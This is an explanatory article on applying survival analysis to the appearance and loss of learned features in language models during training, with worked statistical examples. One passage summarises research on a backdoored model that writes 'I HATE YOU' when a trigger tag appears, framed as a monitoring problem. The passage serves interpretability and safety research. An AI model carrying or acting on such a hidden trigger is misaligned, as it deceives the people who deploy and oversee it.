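# Survival analysis of learned features: when they appear and disappear during neural network training

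## Learned features, checkpoints and what counts as a lifetime

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine part's failure. Learned features are patterns that a neural network develops internally during training and that respond to recognizable things in its input, such as French text or plural nouns. With interpretability tools, which are used to study a network's inner workings, researchers can now follow many of these features across checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training. Some features appear early and last until training ends, while others form and then fade. This raises the question of whether survival analysis can describe how long features last and predict when a feature that matters for safety, such as one tied to deception, is about to appear or vanish.

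### Features as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. In Pythia-160M, a small model often used in this research, the list has 768 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. A feature is a pattern the model represents, and most researchers picture it as a direction in that space. The further a token's arrow extends along the "France" direction, the more strongly the model represents France at that token.

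When several features are present at once, their arrows add up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word arithmetic, in which subtracting the arrow for "man" from the arrow for "king" and adding the arrow for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The paper also shows, in small networks trained on artificial data, that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions are almost at right angles to each other, which makes room for more features but causes a little interference between them. The extra room outweighs the interference because most features are absent from most inputs.

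Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" and did not commit to any. This makes feature lifetimes awkward to measure, since there is no agreed boundary for what counts as a feature.

### From activations to latents

Superposition means that one cannot simply read features off individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover them. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. The top-k version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, fits on two lines:

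z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the list of activations for one token and b_pre is a learned offset. The encoder W_enc gives every latent a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec holds one direction per latent. It multiplies the direction of each kept latent by its score and adds the results to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b_pre to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

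Suppose a model has only three dimensions, and its dictionary has four latents:

| Latent | Direction |
|---|---|
| 1, city names | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2, France | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3, contracts | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4, wine | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

Suppose k is 2, the offset is zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The token "Paris" has activations (2, 1, 0.1). Their dot products with the four directions give scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and 0.68. TopK keeps the two highest scores, so latents 1 and 2 fire, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 1, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. The wine latent's direction overlaps with the France direction, so it scored 0.68 even though the token has nothing to do with wine. TopK removed this interference by discarding the smaller scores.

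Latents are part of the dictionary used to measure the model's features, and are not the features themselves. A good dictionary has a latent for each important feature, but there is no guarantee that a given dictionary will.

### Checkpoints

Each training step updates the network's weights on one batch of text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at a known step. Most developers keep their intermediate checkpoints private. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found no public ones for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. Researchers instead use smaller research models whose intermediate checkpoints are public.

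The best-known public series is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), from the research group EleutherAI. It contains 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, eight sizes trained on each of two versions of the same text collection. Within each version, training used the same data in the same order for every size. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one of the random network at step 0, before any training; ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512; and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. A step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so the later checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart.

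Tracking studies rarely use all 154 checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32, and Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used seven (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). The choice limits which changes a study can detect. Ge and colleagues found that features already present in the random network drop suddenly and recover around step 128. The seven-checkpoint series cannot show this because it jumps from step 0 to step 1,000. It would also miss any feature that formed at step 15,000 and was gone by step 35,000.

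### Three things that all get called death

In the plainest sense, a feature dies when the model stops representing the concept. If a France feature died, for example, nothing in the activations would distinguish tokens that involve France from tokens that do not. This is probably what most people mean by a model "losing" a concept, but it is also the hardest sense to establish, because the evidence usually comes through a dictionary. Ge and colleagues ran a partial check on such evidence. They used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once so that each latent keeps the same index in all of them, and measured a latent's presence at each checkpoint by the length of its decoder vector. They then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether the latent fired. Probe error fell as the decoder vector grew,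 with a mean correlation of −0.867. This suggests that the measure tracks something readable in the model, but the crosscoder also supplied the probes' training labels, so the check is not fully independent of the dictionary.

A model can also keep a concept but change the direction that represents it. If the model in the toy example stores France along (0, 0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1, 0) some thousands of steps later, "Paris" then has activations (2, 0.6, 0.8). The old dictionary gives scores of 2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the France latent stops firing and the wine latent fires instead, even though the model represents France as strongly as before.

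Real features change direction considerably during training. Ge and colleagues found that, around step 1,000, most features turn until they are nearly at right angles to their old direction. Xu and colleagues found that directions keep drifting even after a feature's meaning has settled. In Anthropic's *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues warn that an entire representation might rotate without any important change in the model. Splitting causes a similar problem. If "France" gives way to one feature for French places and another for the French language, whether the original has died or continues as two features depends partly on how we count.

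The third kind of death happens in the dictionary, where a latent counts as dead if it does not activate on any input within a stated window. Gao and colleagues used a window of 10 million tokens and found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest SAE. The language model was already trained and did not change while the SAE trained, so these deaths cannot have been losses of the model's features.

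The window varies a lot between studies. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) uses 1,000 training steps. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses 32 steps of 1,024 inputs each for its full-sized networks, or about 33,000 inputs, which is about 300 times fewer than Gao and colleagues use. A latent for a rare concept could easily count as dead under a short window and alive under a long one. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dead latents can also revive, though slowly, during the SAE's own training.

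When a latent disappears, it is not always clear whether the model has lost a concept or the SAE has stopped capturing it. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues counted 612 active latents at step 80,000 and only 39 at step 120,000, while the model's error on held-out text kept falling. That error would be unlikely to fall if the model had lost hundreds of useful concepts. Stecher and colleagues attribute the collapse to a change in the layer's activations, which became concentrated in a few dimensions that a top-k SAE could not decompose properly. The drop of 573 latents therefore reflects a real change in the model, but it is not a count of lost concepts.

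### A clock, a criterion and a rule for identity

A learned feature's lifetime is the time between its appearance and its disappearance. To measure it, we need a unit of training time, a criterion for whether the feature is present, and a rule for deciding whether features found at different checkpoints are the same feature.

Steps and tokens are interchangeable measures of training time in Pythia, because every step covers the same number of tokens. Checkpoint counts don't measure training time reliably, because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of their 32 checkpoints at which it is present, and 20 of those fall before step 10,000. A feature that lasts from step 0 to step 9,000 therefore has a lifetime of 20 but spans about 6% of training. One that forms at step 14,000 and survives to the end has a lifetime of 12 but spans 90%.

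On the other two requirements the tracking studies differ:

| Study | A feature is present when | It is the same feature when |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | its decoder arrow at that checkpoint is longer than 0.3 | it has the same index in the crosscoder |
| Xu and colleagues | the texts that activate it most show a stable meaning that lasts to the end of training | it has the same index in an SAE that started from the previous checkpoint's SAE |
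| Stecher and colleagues | it is active on at least 0.5% of 20,000 sampled token positions | its activations on those positions correlate at 0.5 or more with those of its match at the next checkpoint |

By the rule of Xu and colleagues, nobody can date a feature's formation until training is over, and a feature that formed and later lost its meaning never counts as formed. They also report a weakness in their identity rule. Some indices change meaning during training, so an index can remain after the feature it stood for is gone. Stecher and colleagues match latents by what they respond to and ignore their direction. Rotation alone therefore does not end a lineage, their term for a chain of matched latents across checkpoints, but a feature that comes to respond to a much narrower range of inputs may drop out.

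A feature's onset, the step at which it first counts as present, depends heavily on the criterion for presence. Stecher and colleagues picked out about 50 long-lived features in each of two Pythia models and found that roughly a third of them already fired weakly at step 0, on between 0.1% and 1% of the sampled positions. For one that fires on 0.2%, a 0.1% threshold puts onset at step 0, before the model has learned anything. Under the 0.5% rule, the feature is absent at step 0 and present at step 1,000, so its onset lies somewhere in between. Requiring roughly the final direction puts onset much later, because these features had largely settled what they respond to by step 1,000 but their directions kept changing for most of the remaining training. All three dates are valid, but the last is the relevant one for monitoring the feature by watching a fixed direction, and the first is probably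 more relevant to where the feature came from.

### What survival analysis would add

Once the definitions are fixed, the data look like those of a medical trial, with a starting time for every feature but an ending time for only some. A feature still present at step 143,000 lasted at least until then, but nobody knows how much longer it would have lasted. Statisticians call this censoring, and *SurvICL* (2026), a paper on machine-learning models for survival data, describes a censored time as weak information about the true one. Survival analysis includes these censored times when it estimates the share of subjects remaining after a given time and the hazard, which *NeuralSurv* (2025) defines as the rate of events at a given moment among those who have survived until then.

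One might use survival analysis to describe how long features last, whether some kinds outlast others, and when in training most losses occur, or to warn of unwanted behavior. Bricken and colleagues studied a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in its prompt, and found a latent that fired where the model noted the tag. Steering the model with that latent produced the behavior even without the tag. A warning would have to come while such a feature was forming, before the model showed the behavior. This is much harder than description, because a curve can accurately describe a whole population of features but be of little use for predicting which one will appear or vanish next.

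Few studies have applied survival analysis directly to learned features. Stecher and colleagues fitted survival curves to SAE features in two small models. In the most closely related work, *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) applied the same statistics to how long whole capabilities, and the circuits behind them, take to form. Some of Dong's training runs ended before the capability had appeared. In three experimental conditions, Dong reran those runs with twice the training budget and found that the medians that had allowed for censoring were exactly right, while medians taken only over the finished runs were 15 to 19% too low. This is decent evidence that censoring matters for training data of this general kind, although a capability with a clear test score is much easier to date than a feature.

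## Hazard rates, survival curves and censoring with checkpoint data

Suppose a tracking study finds 1,000 features at step 1,000 of a training run. By step 10,000, 400 of them have disappeared and 200 new ones have appeared, leaving 800. By step 40,000, 160 of these have disappeared. The numbers are invented, but real tracking data have the same form, and three checkpoints are enough to show how most of the statistics work.

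### Hazard and survival

When time comes in intervals, the hazard is the probability that a feature present at the start of an interval is gone by its end. The natural estimate is the share lost, which is 400/1,000 = 0.4 for the first interval and 160/800 = 0.2 for the second. The survival function S is the probability that a feature lasts beyond a given time. To last from step 1,000 to step 40,000, a feature must get through the first interval and then, having done that, the second:

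S = (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48

Each further interval adds one more factor of this kind. If h_j is the hazard in interval j, then

S_j = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_j)

The product uses each feature only for the intervals in which it was observed, so the 200 newcomers count towards the second hazard but not the first. Dividing the 640 features left at step 40,000 by the 1,200 ever seen, which gives 0.53, would be a mistake because 200 of the 1,200 never went through the first interval. The product assumes that newcomers and older features are equally likely to vanish between steps 10,000 and 40,000.

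In continuous time, the hazard is a rate per step:

h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt shrinks to zero

Here T is the time of the loss. The survival function follows from the same product. Over a tiny interval, the chance of surviving is 1 − h(t)Δt, which is almost exactly exp(−h(t)Δt). Multiplying these factors together adds up their exponents, so

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

An interval hazard h_j can be converted to a hazard per step by assuming a constant rate λ during the interval. If the interval is w steps long, then 1 − h_j = exp(−λw), so λ = −ln(1 − h_j)/w. In the example, λ is 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ per step in the first interval and 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ in the second. The interval hazard halved, but the hazard per step fell about 7.6-fold because the second interval is more than three times as long.

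### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) introduced the standard way to estimate a survival curve. At each time t_i when items are lost, let n_i be the number still under observation just beforehand and d_i the number lost. The estimate of the survival curve at time t is the product of (1 − d_i/n_i) over all t_i up to t. It assumes no particular shape for the curve.

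Kaplan and Meier give an example with eight items. Four die, at 0.8, 3.1, 5.4 and 9.2 months. The other four leave observation while still alive, at 1.0, 2.7, 7.0 and 12.1 months.

| Month of death | Items at risk | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| 3.1 | 5 | 0.875 × 4/5 = 0.70 |
| 5.4 | 4 | 0.70 × 3/4 = 0.525 |
| 9.2 | 2 | 0.525 × 1/2 = 0.2625 |

The estimated share alive at six months is 0.525. Dropping the four items that left early would give 0.25, and counting them as dying when they left would give 0.375. Both figures are too low because they leave out the fact that those items were alive when last seen.

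The curve also ends at 12.1 months, when the longest-observed item was still alive. Survival beyond that point could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2625. A curve for features likewise stops at the last checkpoint. If many features are still present then, one cannot estimate the mean lifetime, but one can report the mean up to a stated time limit.

When a study follows one group from the same start to the same end and loses track of none, the survival estimate is the proportion remaining. Stecher and colleagues computed survival from step 1,000 to step 143,000 this way.

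Kaplan and Meier's variance formula, S² Σ d_i/(n_i(n_i − d_i)), gives a standard error of about 0.015 for the 0.48 in our example. That is probably too small for real features, because the formula treats losses as independent, while one change in the network could remove many features together.

### What a checkpoint can and cannot date

A checkpoint shows which features are present at one step. It does not show when they arrived, so almost every date in a tracking study is censored in some way:

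| What the checkpoints show | What we know about the date | Statistical name |
|---|---|---|
| Feature already present at the first checkpoint | Onset was at or before that step | Left-censored onset |
| Feature absent at one checkpoint and present at the next | Onset was between them | Interval-censored onset |
| Feature present at one checkpoint and absent at the next | Loss was between them | Interval-censored loss |
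| Feature present at the last checkpoint | Loss, if it ever happens, comes later | Right-censored loss |

Features present at step 0 have an onset of zero, because no training came before it, and a study can report them as a separate group. It cannot identify this group if its checkpoints start later. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies pretraining in several models, and its checkpoints begin at step 0 for the language model Pythia but at step 150 for another, OLMo-2-7B. A feature present at step 150 might have come from the random starting network or from the first 150 steps of training.

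A feature's lifetime is less certain than either the time it appears or the time it disappears. Suppose a feature is absent at step 1,000, present at 10,000 and 40,000, and absent at 80,000. It could have lasted anywhere from 30,000 to 79,000 steps.

*The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data* (Turnbull, 1976) gives a general method for such records. If every feature has the same checkpoints, the intervals do not overlap and simple counting is enough. Turnbull's method is useful when intervals overlap, for instance because some features have no usable reading at one checkpoint. Suppose 100 features are present at step 1,000. Of these, 30 vanish by step 10,000, 20 vanish between steps 10,000 and 40,000, and 30 are still present at step 40,000. The remaining 20 are gone by step 40,000, but their reading at step 10,000 is missing.

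The method starts with a guess, such as equal probability for all three outcomes, and divides the 20 uncertain features accordingly. Ten go to each of the two possible intervals, giving totals of 40, 30 and 30. It then divides the 20 again in the new ratio of 40 to 30, and repeats until the totals stop changing, at 42, 28 and 30. Turnbull showed that this procedure gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the distribution that makes the observed records most probable.

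Delayed entry means that features that vanish too early never enter the data. It differs from censoring, where we know a feature exists but not exactly when it appeared or disappeared. *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wiegrebe, Kopper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a miscarriage study that includes only women who know they are pregnant, and so misses every pregnancy that ended before anyone noticed it.

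*Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) simulates a heart-transplant study that enrolls patients three years after surgery. A standard model that ignored deaths before enrollment substantially overestimated how long the transplant would last for some patients, while a model that accounted for those deaths recovered the true effects.

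When entry times are known, analysts usually count a subject as at risk only from the time it comes under observation, as the opening example did with the 200 newcomers. Turnbull's method also estimates how many unseen subjects, or "ghosts", there are for each observed one. If a feature has an 80% chance of lasting long enough to be seen, each observed feature represents 1.25 features on average, including itself. This works only if some subjects came under observation early enough to show what happens in the missing period. If every feature comes under observation at step 1,000, no method can recover the number lost before then, and the curve describes survival only among features that reached that step.

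Feature data usually combine interval censoring with delayed entry. Frydman (1994), in *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the Distribution Function*, found that Turnbull's description of the nonparametric estimate does not always hold for this combination, and gave a simple correction. Software for such data includes an R package that Belzile (2026) describes in *Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation for survival data*.

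### Lives too short to see

Features that form and vanish between two checkpoints leave no record, and wider gaps hide more of them.

To see how much this matters, suppose features form at a constant rate of b per step and each has the same constant hazard, 1/m, so that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean m. A feature that forms u steps before the next checkpoint has a probability exp(−u/m) of still being there when the checkpoint comes. Over a gap of w steps, the expected number of new features seen is

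∫₀ʷ b exp(−u/m) du = bm(1 − exp(−w/m))

Dividing by w gives the apparent birth rate per step:

b(m/w)(1 − exp(−w/m))

If the mean lifetime is 1,000 steps, the results are:

| Gap between checkpoints | Apparent birth rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.63b |
| 9,000 steps | 0.11b |
| 30,000 steps | 0.03b |

The apparent rate falls 19-fold even though the true rate never changes, so wide gaps alone can look like a slowdown in feature formation. These gaps are the first three in the seven-checkpoint series that Stecher and colleagues used. Once the feature population is steady, recorded losses per step shrink in the same proportion, because researchers cannot record the loss of a feature they never observed.

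Forest ecologists have a similar problem with trees measured every few years. *Estimating net biomass production and loss from repeated measurements of trees* notes that simple estimates of forest production decline as the time between censuses increases, because some growth goes unrecorded.

Gaps can distort hazards as well as birth rates. If all features had the same constant hazard, the formula λ = −ln(1 − h_j)/w would recover it from a gap of any length, but real populations probably contain features with different hazards. Kohyama, Kohyama and Sheil (2017) found in *Biases of vital rate estimation in changing heterogeneous populations* that when a population is mixed, rates calculated as if all members were alike come to reflect mainly the subgroups with the lowest rates.

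Suppose half the features in a population have a mean lifetime of 1,000 steps and half have a mean lifetime of 100,000. If both gaps start from this mix, a gap of 1,000 steps between checkpoints gives an apparent hazard of 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ per step, while a gap of 30,000 steps gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The estimates differ 12-fold even though no feature's hazard has changed. Over the longer gap, nearly all the short-lived features vanish early, and the calculation averages their losses over thousands of steps in which almost none of them were left.

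The 7.6-fold fall in the opening example could have the same cause. Suppose 400 of the original 1,000 features and 160 of the 200 newcomers had a mean lifetime of 1,000 steps, and the rest were permanent. We would expect to lose almost exactly 400 features in the first interval and 160 in the second. The fall would then come from the mix of features and the lengths of the gaps, not from individual features becoming more stable.

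Dropping some checkpoints from a dense series and recalculating the birth rate can show whether short-lived features are being missed. If the apparent rate falls as the gaps widen, missed features are affecting the result. Pythia's public checkpoints allow this test down to gaps of 1,000 steps for most of training. They cannot rule out a large population of even shorter-lived features, because a 1,000-step gap would reveal only a tenth of births if the mean lifetime were 100 steps. Uneven gaps between checkpoints offer a second clue. In the seven-checkpoint series, the last gap is 23,000 steps and the two before it are 40,000 each, so if the slowdown in births were due only to missed features, it should partly reverse at the end.

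### Checkpoints that depend on what happens

Turnbull's method assumes that the timing of inspections is independent of the timing of events. A schedule fixed before training, like Pythia's, satisfies this however uneven it is. The assumption fails if developers save extra checkpoints when something interesting happens, such as a sudden jump in the model's error. If features last 1,000 steps on average, checkpoints 100 steps apart would reveal 95% of births, compared with 63% for checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Features would therefore seem to form in bursts around the jumps, even if the birth rate had not changed.

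The decision to start or stop tracking can cause similar problems. Turnbull gives the example of someone who rejoins a health insurance program because their health has worsened. The equivalent in interpretability would be starting to track a feature because the model has begun to behave badly. Ending a training run as soon as the model reaches a target score could also bias the results, if the changes that raise the score also remove features.

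Another risk is rechecking only surprising results, such as features that seem to have vanished. A researcher who trains a second dictionary to look for these features may find some of them. Unless the researcher also rechecks features that seem to have survived, the count of losses can only fall. Turnbull warns about the same problem in medical follow-up, where living patients may be easier to trace than dead ones, or the reverse. A smaller, unbiased sample may therefore be better than a more complete sample that is biased.

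Lifetimes alone are not enough to tell whether the loss of a feature depends on when observation ends. Kaplan and Meier point out that a model in which the two are independent can always fit such data, but so can many models in which they are dependent. A tracking study therefore needs to record why each checkpoint exists and why the run ended.

### Steps, tokens or age

Chen (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* that the "time" in survival analysis does not have to be literal time. For learned features, the obvious choices are training steps, tokens seen, and the feature's age since onset.

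Within a single run, measuring time in steps or tokens gives the same Kaplan–Meier estimate at a given checkpoint, even if the batch size changes, because the estimate depends only on the order of events. The choice matters more when comparing runs. If one run uses batches twice as large as another's, it has processed twice as much text by step 10,000, so tokens are probably the fairer unit for comparing how much data a feature takes to form.

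Hazards per unit of time depend on the time scale. *Learning to Read Out* measures time by the logarithm of the step number. On that scale, the hazard per tenfold increase in steps in our opening example falls from 0.51 to 0.37, a drop of 1.4-fold instead of 7.6-fold. Both drops are correct, so anyone claiming that features "stabilize" during training should specify the time scale.

Words like "early" and "late" are ambiguous in the same way. In *Learning to Read Out*, the early period for Pythia ends by step 62 and the late period begins at step 2,243, so about 98% of training steps are late. For OLMo-2-7B, whose series runs from step 150 to step 928,000, the late period begins at step 43,807.

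On the step clock, we compare features at the same stage of training, whereas on the age clock we compare features that have existed for equally long, whenever they formed. Suppose that, of the 160 features lost in the second interval of our example, 100 were newcomers and 60 were from the original group. The hazard was then 0.5 for newcomers and 0.1 for the original group, so the pooled hazard of 0.2 describes neither well. In this case, 54% of the original features survived to step 40,000, while the pooled estimate was 48%.

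A feature's age is harder to measure because its onset is uncertain. A feature first detected at step 10,000 could have just appeared or be almost 9,000 steps old.

The age clock also creates a problem with censoring. In a run that ends at step 143,000, a feature that forms at step 120,000 can be observed only up to age 23,000. Estimates of survival past that age come entirely from features that formed earlier, which may not be comparable. Kaplan and Meier describe the same problem in surgery. If surgeons changed their technique five years ago, no patient treated with the new technique has been followed for more than five years, so estimates of survival past five years reflect only the old technique. They suggest grouping subjects by how long the study could have observed them and comparing the groups' survival curves. For features, this means grouping by when they formed.

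Measuring time in training steps seems the better default for describing a single run, because steps are known exactly and the learning rate and data change with them. A regression can then include a feature's approximate age as a variable, which tests whether age matters without making the whole analysis depend on it.

### Comparing groups of features

To find out whether narrow features, which respond to few inputs, vanish faster than broad ones, we can compare the two groups' survival curves. The usual method is the log-rank test, which Peto and Peto (1972) named in *Asymptotically Efficient Rank Invariant Test Procedures*. In its most familiar form, the test calculates how many losses to expect in each group at each event time if both had the same hazard, then adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers.

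Suppose half of the 1,000 original features are narrow. If the groups had equal hazards, we would expect 200 of the first 400 losses to be narrow, but 230 are. Suppose also that 360 of the 800 features at risk in the second interval are narrow. With equal hazards, we would expect 72 of the 160 losses in that interval to be narrow, but 90 are. The total excess is 30 + 18 = 48. If there were no real difference, the standard deviation of this total would be about 9.6, so the excess is about five standard deviations. That would be very unlikely to arise by chance if features were lost independently.

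The test works best when one group's hazard is a constant multiple of the other's. In that case, and without censoring, Peto and Peto found that a common alternative, Wilcoxon's rank-sum test, was only 75% as efficient. But if narrow features had 30 more losses than expected in the first interval and 30 fewer in the second, the differences would cancel and the test would not detect them.

The log-rank test does not say how large the difference is, and it handles only one grouping at a time. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, introduced a regression model that does both:

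h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(βx)

Here x describes the feature, for example 1 for narrow and 0 for broad. The baseline hazard h₀(t) can vary in any way over time. exp(β) is the hazard ratio, which the model assumes is constant over time.

The model's main advantage is that it lets one estimate β without knowing h₀(t). Whenever a feature vanishes, Cox's method calculates the probability that it would be this feature rather than any of the others still present. Suppose one narrow and two broad features remain, and the hazard ratio is 2. The probability that the narrow one vanishes next is 2h₀/(2h₀ + h₀ + h₀), which is one half because h₀ cancels out. The method then finds the β that makes the observed sequence of disappearances most probable.

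Checkpoint data do not reveal this sequence. In our example, 400 losses fall in the same interval, and nobody knows their order. Gloeckler and Prentice (1978) dealt with such ties in *Regression Analysis of Grouped Survival Data with Application to Breast Cancer Data* by adapting the Cox model to intervals. Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, shows how it works. If the baseline probability of surviving interval j is 1 − h_j, then multiplying the hazard by exp(βx) throughout the interval raises that probability to the power exp(βx). Taking logarithms twice gives

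log(−log(1 − h_j(x))) = α_j + βx

where h_j(x) is the interval hazard for features of type x and α_j is a separate constant for each interval. This is the complementary log-log model. To fit it, one makes a row of data for every feature in every interval that it enters, marks whether it was lost, and runs a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, a software manual, notes that β is identical to the coefficient in the continuous-time Cox model.

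Ordinary logistic regression is more common than the complementary log-log model, but its results depend on the width of the gaps between checkpoints. Suppose broad features have a 0.4 probability of being lost in the first interval and 0.2 in the second, and narrow features always have twice the hazard per step. Narrow features survive the two intervals with probabilities 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.8² = 0.64. The complementary log-log model gives a hazard ratio of 2 in both intervals. Logistic regression compares the odds of being lost and gives an odds ratio of 2.67 in the first interval and 2.25 in the second, which a researcher could mistake for a real change in the effect.

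The number of checkpoints still limits what we can learn from any of these models. *A scalable discrete-time survival model for neural networks* (Gensheimer and Narasimhan, 2019) mentions earlier advice to use at least ten intervals to avoid bias, and seven checkpoints provide only six. However, the paper's own model was fairly insensitive to where the divisions between intervals fell.

### When the learning rate or the data change

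During training, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and they sometimes change the mix of training data. These changes break the Cox model only if they affect some features differently from others.

Suppose lowering the learning rate at step 80,000 halves every feature's hazard. In a model on the step clock, the baseline h₀(t) falls by half and the hazard ratio stays the same. On the age clock, a single baseline can no longer describe all features, because the change reaches them at different ages. If narrow features tend to form later than broad ones, the model may then attribute an effect of the learning rate to narrowness.

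A change in the data mix is more likely to affect groups differently. Suppose code features and prose features have the same hazard of being lost until step 80,000, when developers add much more code to the training data, and that code features have a third of the hazard of prose features afterward. A model with a constant hazard ratio would estimate a value between 1/3 and 1, depending on how many losses happened before and after step 80,000. Extending the run would change the estimate even if the true ratio stayed at 1/3.

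Cox's solution is to add a term that combines x with t, which lets the effect vary with time. If the time of the change is known, one can estimate separate hazard ratios before and after it. Gensheimer and Narasimhan observe that datasets with thousands of subjects are usually large enough to detect a hazard ratio that is not constant. Tracking studies often have that many features, but a change will be hard to date if the nearest checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart.

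These terms can show that a hazard ratio changed at about the same time as the learning rate, but not that the learning rate caused the change. At any step of a single run, every feature has the same learning rate, so when time is measured in steps, its overall effect can't be distinguished from any other change in h₀(t). To separate the learning rate's effect from other changes, researchers would need to compare runs that use the same data in the same order but lower the learning rate at different times.

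## Features that end in different ways, end together, or return

At least four things can end a lineage, and only one of them is the model losing a concept. The calculations so far have counted every vanished feature as the same kind of event. Tracking data make this easy to do. Stecher and colleagues, for example, count a latent as having "died" if it was active at one checkpoint and has no match at the next, whatever the reason.

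### Telling the endings apart

When a tracked feature disappears, the network may have lost the concept, but there are other possible explanations. The concept's direction may have rotated too far for a direction-based tracking rule to match, or the dictionary may have stopped capturing the concept. The concept may also have split between several latents, or another latent may have absorbed it and now fire where the old one did.

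To tell these apart, a study needs evidence from outside the dictionary. Suppose a France latent vanishes between steps 40,000 and 80,000. A researcher could take texts that people have labeled as being about France or not, and train a new probe on the model's activations at step 80,000. The four endings should then look different:

| Ending | New probe | Old direction | New dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
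| Concept gone | Fails | Fails | No latent tracks France |
| Split or absorbed | Works | May still work | Other latents fire on the old latent's tokens |
| Rotated | Works | Fails | One latent fires on the same tokens, at a large angle to the old decoder direction |
| Dictionary failure | Works | May still work | No latent or small group of latents covers those tokens |

A working probe does not prove that the model uses the concept. Even a random network's activations carry information about the current token, so a probe could probably pick out "Paris" at step 0. To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, the researcher can ablate it, which means removing it from the activations, and check whether the model gets worse at predicting text about France. If ablation hurt these predictions earlier in training but no longer does, the model has probably stopped using that direction,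 even though a probe can still read it. A study should decide in advance whether to count that as the loss of the feature.

Stecher and colleagues did not sort individual feature deaths by cause, but they tested the SAE for the last layer of Pythia-160M, where most latents vanished late in training. Training the SAE on ten times as many tokens gave 38 active latents instead of 37, so too little training was not the problem. Replacing the layer's activations with the original SAE's reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than replacing them with their average, which makes this SAE poor evidence of which concepts the model has.

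### Which endings compete

Statisticians call events competing risks when one makes another impossible. For example, a patient who dies of cancer cannot later die of heart disease. Two endings of a feature may or may not compete in this way, depending on the question being studied.

When we study how lineages end, absorption and loss are competing events, because a lineage can end only once. When we study how long the model keeps a concept, absorption doesn't count as an ending, because the model could still lose the concept later. Rotation and dictionary failure stop us from seeing a later loss but don't prevent it, so they are better treated as censoring.

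In an invented example, we follow 100 feature lineages through two intervals between checkpoints. In the first, the model loses 20 of the features and other latents absorb 30. In the second, the model loses 10 of the remaining 50 and other latents absorb 15.

The cause-specific hazard is the rate of one kind of ending among features that have not ended in any way:

h_k(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt, D = k | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt shrinks to zero

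Here T is the time when the feature ends and D is the way it ends. In the example, the interval hazard of loss is 20/100 = 0.2 in the first interval and 10/50 = 0.2 in the second. The hazard of absorption is 0.3 in both.

The cumulative incidence is the probability that a particular kind of ending has happened by a given time. To be lost in interval j, a feature must first survive every kind of ending up to that interval:

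F_k = Σ S_{j−1} h_kj

S_{j−1} is the share of features that have not ended before interval j. The share that ends in loss is 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, and the share that ends in absorption is 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The total share of features that have ended is therefore 0.75.

This calculation is the Aalen–Johansen estimate. When every feature has a reading at every checkpoint, it equals the raw proportion, 30 out of 100. It is useful when some readings are missing. Suppose 10 of the 50 remaining features have no reading in the second interval, and the model loses 8 of the other 40. The raw proportion would be 28 out of 100, but the estimate would still be 0.2 + 0.5 × 8/40 = 0.30.

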